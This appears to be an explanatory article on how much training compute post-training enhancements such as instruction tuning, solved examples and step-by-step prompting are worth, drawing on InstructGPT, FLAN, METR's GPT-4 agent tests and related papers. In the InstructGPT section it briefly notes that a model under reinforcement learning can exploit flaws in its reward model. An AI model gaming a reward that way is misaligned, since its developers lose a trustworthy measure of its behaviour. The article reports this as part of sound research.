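# How much training compute individual post-training enhancements are worth

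## What does it mean to say an enhancement is worth ten times more training compute?

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a language model after its main training run. Examples include prompting the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, connecting it to a calculator or search engine, generating many answers and submitting the best one, and training it further on a small, carefully chosen dataset. These techniques can raise a model's test scores as much as a far larger training run would, often at a small fraction of the cost. Researchers therefore measure their value in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If an enhancement is worth ten times more training compute, a developer without it would need ten times as many operations to reach the same score. That factor of ten is the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain,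 or CEG.

Measuring enhancements in training compute is useful because raw scores are hard to compare across tests. Ten extra percentage points on a mathematics test may reflect a very different amount of progress from ten extra points on a general-knowledge test, and some tests do not use percentages at all. More training compute tends to raise scores on nearly all tests, so it can serve as a common unit.

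### Training compute and test scores

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, which software has split into tokens (words or fragments of words). Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and produces a base model. Developers then usually fine-tune the base model by training it further on a much smaller, chosen dataset. Pretraining has usually been the largest stage, but it doesn't have to be. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, according to *AI software progress*, a collection of analyses from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

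The usual measure of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. A simple rule estimates how many a pretraining run takes:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The factor of 6 covers both making a prediction and working backwards from the error to correct the parameters. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026) applies the rule to BERT large, an early language model from Google. With 303.4 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens, the run comes to about 6e18 FLOP (a 6 followed by 18 zeros). Epoch AI uses the same arithmetic for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. Its 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens give 3.8e25 FLOP, roughly six million times as much.

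Researchers measure the effect of extra training compute with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Epoch AI plotted scores against estimated training compute on two of them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, most models trained with less than 1e24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard high-school competition problems, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, with much more scatter. Because multiplying compute by a given factor adds a roughly constant number of points, a gain in points can be converted into a factor of compute, and that factor grows quickly as the gain gets larger.

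The relationship between compute and scores is less regular for models straight out of pretraining. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks and found that a base model with more compute quite often scored lower than one with less. For post-trained models, the near-best score at a given level of pretraining compute rose along a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards a ceiling. Epoch AI's trend also rests largely on chat and instruction-tuned versions, and its prompts asked for step-by-step work. So the "plain" model in a comparison is usually just one without the technique under study, and a reader has to check what else the baseline already includes.

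### The definition

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave the definition that most later work follows. Take a model with training compute C, apply the enhancement and record the score. Then estimate C', the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need for that same score. The gain is the ratio:

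CEG = C' / C

Both models should be compute-optimal, meaning the developer split the budget between model size and data to get the best result. Otherwise part of C' is wasted, and the enhancement looks more valuable than it is. A CEG of 1 means the enhancement made no difference on that test, and a value below 1 means it lowered the score.

C' is often the training compute of a model that nobody has trained, and for very large gains it may be that of a model nobody could train at present. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) notes that there isn't enough pretraining data for a run many orders of magnitude larger than those behind the leading models of the time. A CEG of 1,000 is therefore best read as an extrapolation of the relationship between training compute and performance, not as a gain a developer could get by buying more chips.

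### Two ways to estimate it

Suppose a laboratory has trained three plain models of the same family and applied an enhancement to the smallest.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Plain model | Enhanced model |
|---|---|---|
| 1e22 | 40% | 55% |
| 1e23 | 50% | not tested |
| 1e24 | 60% | not tested |

The cautious method is to find a smaller enhanced model that beats a larger plain one. Here the enhanced 1e22 model scores 55%, while the plain 1e23 model scores 50%. A plain model would therefore need more than 1e23 FLOP to match the enhanced one, so the CEG is greater than 1e23 / 1e22 = 10. The only assumption about the shape of the curve is that plain scores keep rising with compute. On the same assumption, the CEG is also below 100, because the plain 1e24 model scores more than 55%.

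That caution makes the estimate coarse, since enhanced scores of 51% and 59% would both have produced the bound "more than 10".

The other method fits a curve to the plain models and reads it backwards. Write the curve as P = f(C), where P is the score. The compute that corresponds to the enhanced score is then f⁻¹(P), and the CEG is f⁻¹(P) / C. In the example the three plain scores lie on a straight line against the logarithm of compute, with 10 points for each tenfold increase:

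P = 40 + 10 × log₁₀(C / 1e22)

Setting P to 55 gives log₁₀(C / 1e22) = 1.5, so C' is 10^1.5 times 1e22, about 3.2e23 FLOP, and the CEG is about 32. For any straight line of this kind the calculation shortens to

CEG = 10^(points gained / points per tenfold increase in compute)

The slope of the plain curve is in the exponent, so the result is very sensitive to it. A 15-point gain is worth about 32 times the compute if a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, about 6 times if it adds 20, and 1,000 times if it adds 5. On Epoch AI's measured slopes, a 10-point gain would be worth about 7 times the compute on GPQA Diamond and about 4 times on MATH Level 5. A huge CEG can mean that the enhancement helps a lot, or merely that extra compute does little for scores on that test.

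The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. A sigmoid flattens near its ceiling, so a gain of a few points there can correspond to an enormous amount of compute, and a score above the ceiling has no compute equivalent. Epoch AI fitted sigmoids in its study of reasoning models, while Davidson and colleagues used simpler curves and asked for plain models of at least three sizes. Three is few, but data on more sizes are seldom available. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that scaling coefficients differ by model family and benchmark, so an estimate for one family's curve doesn't carry over to another's. It also notes that researchers often fit these coefficients on only three to five models.

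The backward reading also works for quantities other than test scores. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses it to measure the harm from repeating text in pretraining data. It compares models by their loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For runs without repetition, the fitted curve is L = 2.365 + 6.647e5 × C^(−0.317), where C is training compute and 2.365 is a floor that the loss stays above however much compute is used. For a model with 344 million parameters trained on repeated data, solving for C at its loss and dividing by the compute actually used gave about 0.67, meaning a run without repetition would have reached the same loss with about two thirds of the compute.

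### A gain belongs to a scale

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* explains a CEG of 2 as reaching the same loss with half the compute. This measures the compute a developer saves, while C'/C measures the compute they would have to add without the enhancement. The two numbers are equal only if the enhancement shifts the whole curve sideways by a constant factor.

Suppose that in the invented example the enhanced models gain 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, while the plain ones still gain 10. The enhancement is then worth either 32 or 10 times the compute, depending on whether the models are compared at a score of 55% or 40%. The enhanced 1e22 model still scores 55%, and a plain model needs 32 times the compute to match it. An enhanced model needs 1e21 FLOP to score 40%, and a plain model needs 1e22, or ten times as much.

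The size of a gain can depend on the performance level at which it is measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small models of two designs, the Transformer, which underlies today's language models, and the older LSTM. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a lenient loss threshold and 29 times as efficient at a stricter one. The paper therefore treats the CEG as a function of compute rather than a single number. Its experiments concern changes to pretraining at very small scale, so the particular values don't carry over to post-training. But post-training gains can also vary with scale. Davidson and colleagues observed that some enhancements, such as step-by-step prompting, help large models more than small ones. They computed each gain at the scale of the original experiment and declined to extrapolate.

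### The 2023 review

Most published CEG figures for individual techniques come from that paper by Davidson and colleagues, "the 2023 review" for short. Its four authors worked at Open Philanthropy, UC Berkeley, Epoch and the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. They ran no experiments of their own. For each technique they took a paper that reported results with and without it, looked for suitable pairs of models and calculated a bound or a fitted estimate. They sorted the techniques into five types:

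- tool enhancements, which teach a model to use something like a web browser
- prompting enhancements, which change the text that the model receives
- scaffolding enhancements, programs that organise a model's steps or pass information between copies of it
- solution choice enhancements, which generate several candidate answers and select among them
- data enhancements, which produce more or better material for fine-tuning

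Many of the review's figures are ratios of model sizes, because compute is proportional to parameters when a developer trains every model in a family on the same number of tokens. OpenAI trained all sizes of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the version with 175 billion parameters took 175 / 6.7 ≈ 26 times the compute of the version with 6.7 billion. Google's PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so the ratios of the largest to the other two are about 67 and 9. An entry such as "more than 26" reflects the gap between two models that happened to exist, so a technique worth 30 times more compute could produce the same entry as one worth 300 times more.

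Where several pairs on one benchmark qualified, the estimate was normally the highest ratio. This is sound for lower bounds, since "more than 10" is more informative than "more than 3" when both are true, but with noisy scores it also favours pairs whose ratio is high by chance. When a paper reported several unenhanced baselines, the comparison used the best of them, which lowers the estimate.

The review found that most of the enhancements had a CEG above 5 and some above 20. Epoch AI's summary, which has the same title, gives a typical range of 5 to 30 on relevant benchmarks. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, though some techniques needed far more compute to produce each answer. The authors had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the set as a whole was informative about the typical size of the benefit. That seems fair for the lower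 end of the range, but the evidence is weaker for the very large values, which depend most on the shape of the baseline curve. A later table of software progress estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter labels the review's figures as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

### What a gain on one benchmark leaves open

A CEG of 10 on a mathematics test does not make a model equal to one trained with ten times the compute. The larger model would probably also write better code, know more facts and make fewer translation errors, whereas giving a model a calculator would mainly improve its arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues, who introduced the measure, note that enhancements are often specific to one domain, while the benefits of more pretraining tend to be general. Some enhancements, such as prompting for step-by-step reasoning, help across many kinds of task, but a single benchmark cannot establish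 that.

Confusing the two readings leads to apparent contradictions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on compute limits in AI regulation, cites the review for the view that enhancements are unlikely to make a model match one with orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. But the review concludes that enhancements can cheaply deliver improvements that would otherwise take one or two orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. Both statements can be true if the review's orders of magnitude refer to scores on particular benchmarks and the regulatory paper's limit refers to a model's overall abilities.

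Separate gains also don't always multiply. Two techniques worth 5 and 4 times more training compute on the same test may be worth less than 20 times more together, because they may correct the same errors. Gundlach and colleagues checked this for changes to pretraining and found that the individual gains multiplied to 21.7, while the combined changes delivered 7.9. Davidson and colleagues suspected similar diminishing returns for post-training enhancements but had too little data to measure them.

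For some tasks the ratio is undefined. A language model without tools cannot browse the web or run a program, however much compute went into its training, so no C' exists for tasks that require either.

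## How much is instruction tuning worth?

A base model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog travelling back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story requests instead. Instruction tuning trains a model further on examples of requests and good answers so that it does what people ask. Estimates of its compute-equivalent gain range from below 1 to more than 3,900, depending largely on the test. The highest comes from InstructGPT, a set of tuned GPT-3 models that OpenAI described in 2022.

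### How OpenAI built InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started from GPT-3 base models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and trained each further in three stages. About 40 contractors provided the human feedback.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, which came from the contractors themselves and from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

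In the second stage the contractors ranked answers instead of writing them. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they put several model outputs in order of quality. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. If two answers to the same prompt score r₁ and r₂, the estimated chance that a person prefers the first is

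P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the contractors' choices. In a separate check, reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were not in their training data, fairly close to the 73% rate at which the contractors agreed with one another.

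The last stage was reinforcement learning. The supervised model wrote answers to customers' prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the supervised model so that its answers would score higher. The researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original supervised model, since a model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's pretraining text, because without it the tuned models got worse at translation and reading comprehension. InstructGPT is the version trained with this mixture.

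Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 0.13% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is about 8.6e19 operations.) The reinforcement learning run took 60, or about 1.6%. Davidson and colleagues estimated only 0.31% for the whole procedure, based on the number of tokens in the reinforcement learning answers. Their figure is probably lower because it leaves out the pretraining text mixed into training.

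In the main test, contractors compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and in 71 ± 4% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, with or without the worked examples.

### From 130 to 3,900

The 1.3B result gives a lower bound on InstructGPT's CEG. Within the GPT-3 family, training compute is proportional to model size, so the 175B model took 175 / 1.3 ≈ 135 times as much as the 1.3B model, which Davidson and colleagues round to 130. InstructGPT's CEG is therefore above 130 when measured by preference.

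Davidson and colleagues got the figure of 3,900 by multiplying lower bounds for the two stages of instruction tuning (30 × 130). They judged that supervised fine-tuning improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in model size would, and that reinforcement learning improved on supervised fine-tuning by more than a 130-fold increase would. A footnote to this passage instead gives 4 × 130 = 520, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The footnote may be left over from an earlier choice of models to compare, since 30 matches the ratio between the 175B and 6B models, while 4 is close to the ratio between the 6B and 1.3B models.

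Even without the discrepancy, the figure of 3,900 depends on an untested assumption. The 1.3B InstructGPT did better than a 175B model that had only supervised fine-tuning. Multiplying by 30 assumes that this 175B model would match a prompted GPT-3 thirty times its size, with more than 5 trillion parameters. No such model existed. The factor of 30 evidently comes from the 6B model, and nobody checked whether it holds at 175B.

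The prompt that OpenAI gave GPT-3 is a good reason to doubt the whole scale. Two of the InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the team used the best one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this prompt alone raised GPT-3's win rate more than a 130-fold increase in size would. Multiplying that in as well would take the total above 500,000. An hour of prompt writing can only be worth that much if extra pretraining compute does very little for the win rate.

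OpenAI also optimised InstructGPT for preference. A reward model learnt to predict which answers contractors would prefer, and reinforcement learning then pushed InstructGPT towards those answers. Davidson and colleagues call their metric overly optimistic for this reason. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, and that the results barely changed on prompts customers had written for GPT-3 itself. So InstructGPT had probably not just learnt the quirks of 40 people. But these checks still measured how much people liked the answers, and a model can become much more pleasant to use without becoming better at reading or arithmetic.

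### Scores on standard tests

OpenAI also ran the models on public benchmarks. The table gives some of the scores on a scale of 0 to 100. For HellaSwag, SQuADv2, DROP and translation, the prompt included solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 1.3B | InstructGPT 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (answers both true and informative) | 19.3 | 25.1 | 28.5 | 68.9 |
| News summaries (overlap with a reference summary) | 18.2 | 19.6 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
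| HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation) | 55.0 | 79.1 | 55.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 58.9 | 69.8 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 25.4 | 35.3 | 23.9 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 31.4 | 39.9 | 27.7 | 36.8 |

On the last four tests, scores depend heavily on model size and hardly at all on tuning. A straight line through the two GPT-3 scores, inverted as in the previous section, gives the 175B model a CEG of about 1.8 on HellaSwag, 1.1 on SQuADv2, 0.4 on DROP and 0.16 on translation. The line rests on only two points, so only the rough size of these numbers is meaningful, but all four are far below 130.

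Davidson and colleagues found a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 130 on only three public benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and two summarisation sets, one of news articles and one of Reddit posts. On all three, the 1.3B InstructGPT outscored the 175B GPT-3.

The summarisation scores show how little a CEG can mean. GPT-3 gained only 1.4 points between 1.3B and 175B parameters, and the 6B model scored 19.7, slightly above the 175B model. Extending a straight line through the smallest and largest models would turn InstructGPT's 3.2-point gain at 1.3B into a CEG of about 70,000. The appendix to the InstructGPT paper also lists the same twelve scores, to three decimal places, for summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. Two different datasets are very unlikely to produce identical scores, so one row is probably a copying mistake.

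On TruthfulQA, if the score counts only whether answers are true, the 1.3B GPT-3 gets 31.2%, the 1.3B InstructGPT 29.7% and the 175B GPT-3 28.4%. The method gives a bound of 130 because the tuned 1.3B model beats the 175B GPT-3, even though tuning made the 1.3B model slightly worse. The apparent gain exists because GPT-3 became less truthful with size on this prompt. The problem disappears if the score counts only answers that are both true and informative, and the improvement at 175B is large.

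An experiment in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) conflicts with the preference results. On the task of removing offensive words from a sentence, GPT-3 scored 1.1% at about 1.3B parameters and 38.5% at 175B, while InstructGPT scored 2.5% and 35.6% at the same sizes. Instruction tuning left the small model far behind the large one and gave no benefit at 6.7B or 175B.

### Tuning on existing datasets

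Before InstructGPT, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) tried instruction tuning without any new human answers. For *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, they took 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and question answering, and wrote ten instruction templates for each. They then fine-tuned a 137B base model on the mixture, using less than 2% as many training steps as pretraining. To test whether the model had learnt to follow instructions in general, they sorted the datasets into twelve types of task and left out of fine-tuning every dataset of the type being tested.

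The tuned model, FLAN, beat the 175B GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had solved examples in its prompt. This comparison gives no usable CEG because FLAN's base model may well have used as much training compute as GPT-3 or more. The base model had almost as many parameters as GPT-3, and Google had a corpus of 2.49 trillion tokens to train it on, while GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens in training.

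The comparison across sizes within the Google family is more informative, covering tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. On unseen types of task, tuning raised the scores of the two largest models and lowered those of the other three, so the CEG was above 1 for the two largest and below 1 for the rest. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity. The two sizes that benefited differ by only a factor of two, so even if the tuned 68B model clearly beat the untuned 137B one, that would show only that the CEG was above 2.

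The gain from instruction tuning also depended on the kind of task. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun resolution. Many of these tests involve finishing a sentence, which the model already learned to do in pretraining, so an instruction adds little.

OpenAI later compared the two approaches by fine-tuning the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN collection. On customers' prompts, the tuned model did about as well as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt and worse than GPT-3 tuned on the 13,000 human-written answers. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN-tuned model 78 ± 4% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the FLAN-tuned model's weaker results to the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

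### METR's test of GPT-4

Human preference is a poor indicator of whether a model can complete a piece of work. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measured task completion more directly in March 2024. It had access to the base version of GPT-4 and the versions OpenAI released in March and June 2023, so it could see how OpenAI's post-training changed a single model.

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups. They included programming, repairing a faulty server, answering hard science questions with web access and making numerical estimates. Each model ran inside a simple program that let it issue commands to a computer, see the results and decide what to do next. The base model also received an example of an agent at work. Every attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, and success rates had levelled off by that point.

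| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple program | 5 ± 2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release, simple program | 30 ± 6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release, METR's best program | 38 ± 6% |

METR estimates that OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points, about the same as the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both ran in METR's best program. That program had more tools, better prompts and a reward model that chose among eight possible actions at each step. It added 8 points, a gain that was not statistically significant.

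If post-training is worth about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, its CEG is GPT-4's training compute divided by GPT-3.5's. OpenAI has published neither number. Davidson and colleagues used estimates of about 2e24 FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2e25 FLOP for GPT-4, which would make the CEG roughly 10.

That figure depends heavily on which models METR compared. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had both already gone through post-training, whereas a CEG is defined using a curve through plain models. GPT-4's base model solved 5% of the tasks, so even if a GPT-3.5 base model solved none, the plain curve would rise by at most 5 points for that tenfold increase in compute. On a straight line with that slope, a 25-point gain is worth at least 100,000 times the compute. The estimate of 10 is more sensible because it uses models that can do the tasks, but it measures the value of post-training against the difference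 between two tuned models.

The estimate also has biases in both directions. METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, and a better prompt would have narrowed the gap. It also left out some groups of tasks on which a later GPT-4 agent had no success, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents of about that ability. On the other hand, METR developed its agent mainly on GPT-4, so it may have overestimated the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which case it underestimated how much compute the 26 points are worth. Part of the gain may also come from practice at using tools rather than from instruction tuning, if OpenAI's post-training included such practice.

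### Drawing out an ability or adding one

Instruction tuning can improve a model by bringing out abilities the base model already had but did not show when asked, or by teaching it new ones. One way to tell these apart is to give the base model a few solved examples and see whether it then matches the tuned model.

OpenAI tested its models on SST, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. Without examples in the prompt, the 1.3B GPT-3 scored 59.2% and the 1.3B InstructGPT scored 81.2%. The 6B GPT-3 scored only 61.6%, so tuning was worth more than 4.6 times the compute. With 15 examples, the 1.3B GPT-3 scored 84.2% and the 1.3B InstructGPT 83.8%, and the gain disappeared. The small base model could already classify reviews, and either tuning or examples showed it what to do.

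TruthfulQA fits this pattern less well. When the 175B GPT-3 was told to answer "I have no comment" unless it was certain, its share of true answers doubled from 28% to 57%. But the share that were both true and informative fell slightly, to 23%, because the model avoided errors by declining to answer. InstructGPT reached 69% with no such instruction. We can't tell from these scores whether tuning brought out knowledge that this prompt could not or taught the model something about when to trust its own answers.

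InstructGPT's behaviour outside its training data generally favours the first reading. The model could write the French frog story even though over 96% of its training prompts were in English, so its roughly 13,000 demonstrations did not teach it French.

Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 essay by one of the developers of the open model OLMoE, extends this view to current practice, arguing that most of post-training extracts and amplifies behaviour that the base model picked up in pretraining. The developers raised OLMoE's average on their own set of evaluations from 35 to 48 by changing the post-training while leaving most of the pretraining alone. Both versions were already instruction-tuned, so the 13-point gain is the difference between better and worse tuning. Converting it to a compute equivalent would require scores for larger models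 in the same family, but it shows that "instruction-tuned" covers a wide range of quality. This fits the finding of Zhang and colleagues that scores follow compute more regularly after post-training than before it. Post-training seems to determine how much of the ability set by compute shows up in a model's scores.

The case that instruction tuning teaches new skills rests mainly on mathematics. Interconnects cites OpenMathInstruct 2, a collection of worked problems on which models kept improving with up to 14.3 million examples, far more than a model would need just to learn the right format. The essay counters that most of the gain came early in training, and that reinforcement learning on only a few thousand problems has since done better. This is persuasive about efficiency but doesn't rule out new skills, and the essay acknowledges that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

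## How much does prompting a model to reason step by step add?

Unlike instruction tuning, prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so it needs no further training. Two prompting techniques have published compute-equivalent gains: putting solved examples in the prompt, and getting the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For step-by-step reasoning, the estimates range from 1.2–2 on tests of knowledge and common sense to more than 67 on a letter puzzle. These estimates come from 2022 and 2023 models. Many newer models write out their reasoning without being prompted to, so the prompt adds less.

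### Solved examples in the prompt

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) tested GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each size was tested with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with one (one-shot) and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Training compute is again proportional to the number of parameters.

Davidson and colleagues used these results to estimate the CEG on three benchmarks. On PhysicalQA, which tests everyday physical common sense, and CoQA, which asks questions in a conversation about a passage, they judged that the 6.7B model with examples beat a 13B model with one example or none. That gives a CEG of about 13 / 6.7 ≈ 2. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, the 6.7B model with examples beat the 175B model without them, so the CEG is more than 26.

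OpenAI's full results weaken the PhysicalQA estimate. The 6.7B model scored 77.8% with many examples, the same as the 13B model with one. Without examples, the 6.7B model scored 78.0% and the 13B model 78.5%. Measured against the zero-shot baseline, examples slightly lowered the 6.7B model's score, so their CEG was just under 1.

The SuperGLUE bound of 26 could be much higher or somewhat lower. The 1.3B model with examples averaged 60.0, already above the 175B model's zero-shot 58.2, which would raise the bound to more than 130. But one of the eight tasks asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and without examples GPT-3 scored 0% on it at every size. Guessing would give about 50%, so the zeros probably reflect the answer format or the scoring, not the models' ability. Giving the 175B model 50% on that task would lift its zero-shot average to about 64.5. The smallest model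 to beat that with examples is the 13B one, at 66.9, which would lower the bound to about 13.

Examples often help by showing the model what kind of answer is needed. In LAMBADA, the task is to predict the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage itself indicates that only one word is missing. OpenAI's examples presented the task as filling in a blank. With them, the 2.7B model scored 78.1%, above the 175B model's zero-shot 76.2%, which gives a CEG of more than 64. The smallest model's score fell from 42.7% to 22.0% with examples.

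### Showing the working

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared prompts whose solved examples gave only final answers with prompts whose examples also included the working. The comparison therefore measures what the working adds to solved examples. One question was how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after an example that gave only a final answer, but when the example worked through a similar problem in steps, it subtracted 20, added 6 and answered 9.

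For most of the arithmetic tests the researchers used the same eight hand-written examples. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, these raised the score of Google's 540B PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. That gain has no direct compute equivalent, because Google trained no larger PaLM to compare it with. Davidson and colleagues therefore looked at the smaller PaLM models:

- On GSM8K and MAWPS, another set of word problems, the 62B model with step-by-step examples beat the 540B model without them. The CEG is about 9.
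- The Sports task asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The 8B and 62B models both gained more from step-by-step examples than from a roughly ninefold increase in size.
- In letter concatenation, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so "Lady Gaga" becomes "ya". The 8B model with step-by-step examples beat the 540B model without them, and the CEG is more than 67. On names longer than those in the examples, the bound was 9.

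The figure of 9 for word problems is also a lower bound, since the smaller model scored higher. The letter puzzle deserves less weight. Wei and colleagues call it a toy task because the examples already contain the whole method, and the model only has to repeat it with new letters.

Other gains were smaller. The 540B PaLM improved by only 1.8 points on ASDiv, a varied set of word problems, and hardly at all on CSQA, a test of common sense. On single-step problems, step-by-step reasoning made little difference or lowered the score. It also hurt most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. On GSM8K, the 8B version of LaMDA, another Google model, fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, while the 137B version rose from 6.5% to 14.3%. The CEG was therefore below 1 for the small model and above 1 for the large one.

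Wei and colleagues expect step-by-step prompting to help most when the task is hard and takes several steps, the model is large, and scores rise little with model size. A small rise in scores with model size also inflates the CEG. Without step-by-step prompting, LaMDA gained only 3.3 points on GSM8K between 8B and 137B. Extrapolating a line through those two scores would convert the 7.8 points that prompting added at 137B into a CEG of about 800, even though the prompted model still got 86% of the problems wrong.

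The gain seems to come from the reasoning itself. When the researchers had the model write a row of dots in place of its reasoning, the score stayed at about the baseline, so extra computation alone was not the cause. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023) also found evidence against the extra-computation explanation in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

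The choice of examples in the prompt can greatly affect the score. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, the model scored 99.6% with examples written by one of Wei's co-authors and 71.4% with examples written by another, compared with 50% without step-by-step reasoning. A CEG for step-by-step prompting therefore depends partly on how well the prompt is written.

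### Much smaller gains in a different family

Davidson and colleagues made another estimate from data that Lanham and colleagues collected to study whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answer. The data cover one family of unnamed proprietary models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The models range from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, according to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024).

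For each benchmark, Davidson and colleagues plotted the 52B and 175B models' scores without step-by-step reasoning against the logarithm of model size and drew a line through them. They then used the line to estimate how large a model would have to be to match, without step-by-step reasoning, the score the 52B model got with it.

| Benchmark | Subject | CEG at 52B |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | choosing the sensible continuation | 2.0 |
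| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 1.7 |
| ARC (challenge) | harder school science | 1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 1.4 |
| ARC (easy) | easier school science | 1.4 |
| LogiQA | logical reasoning | 1.3 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 1.2 |
| AQuA | algebra word problems | 0.05 |

The 175B model is about 3.4 times the size of the 52B one. A CEG of 2.0 on this scale means that step-by-step reasoning raised the score about 57% as much as the larger size did, and a CEG of 1.2 means about 15% as much. Reasoning raised the score less than moving to the next larger model did on each of the first seven benchmarks.

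The AQuA figure is meaningless because the plain 175B model scored lower than the plain 52B model. The line relating score to model size therefore slopes downwards, and the method converts an improvement into the equivalent of a model one twentieth of the size. Step-by-step reasoning clearly helped at 175B, where it added more than 10 percentage points on AQuA.

Davidson and colleagues give two reasons why these estimates are so much lower than those from PaLM. Apart from AQuA, these benchmarks involve little mathematics or symbol manipulation. The largest PaLM models had also trained on too little text for their size, which made the plain 540B model easier to beat.

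They expect this problem to be smaller for the proprietary models because the study came well after research on better ways to divide compute between model size and data. But their calculation assumes that the 52B and 175B models were trained on the same number of tokens, as Google's PaLM models were. If that's right, the 175B model may be undertrained too, though the distortion should be smaller because the model sizes span a 3.4-fold range, compared with 67-fold for PaLM.

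These data cannot show how much each reason contributes, because AQuA, the only benchmark in both sets of experiments, is also the only one without a usable estimate.

### Where the reasoning helps

Later work strongly supports the explanation that the gain depends on the kind of task. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three machine learning and language conferences in 2024 and found 110 that compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Step-by-step reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

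Neither average converts exactly into compute, because the comparisons span many tests and models. Roughly, a 12.3-point gain would be worth about five times the compute on Epoch AI's slope for MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition math problems. A 0.7-point gain would be worth about 1.1 times the compute on its slope for GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. These values are fairly close to the estimates from PaLM on word problems and from the proprietary models on general tests.

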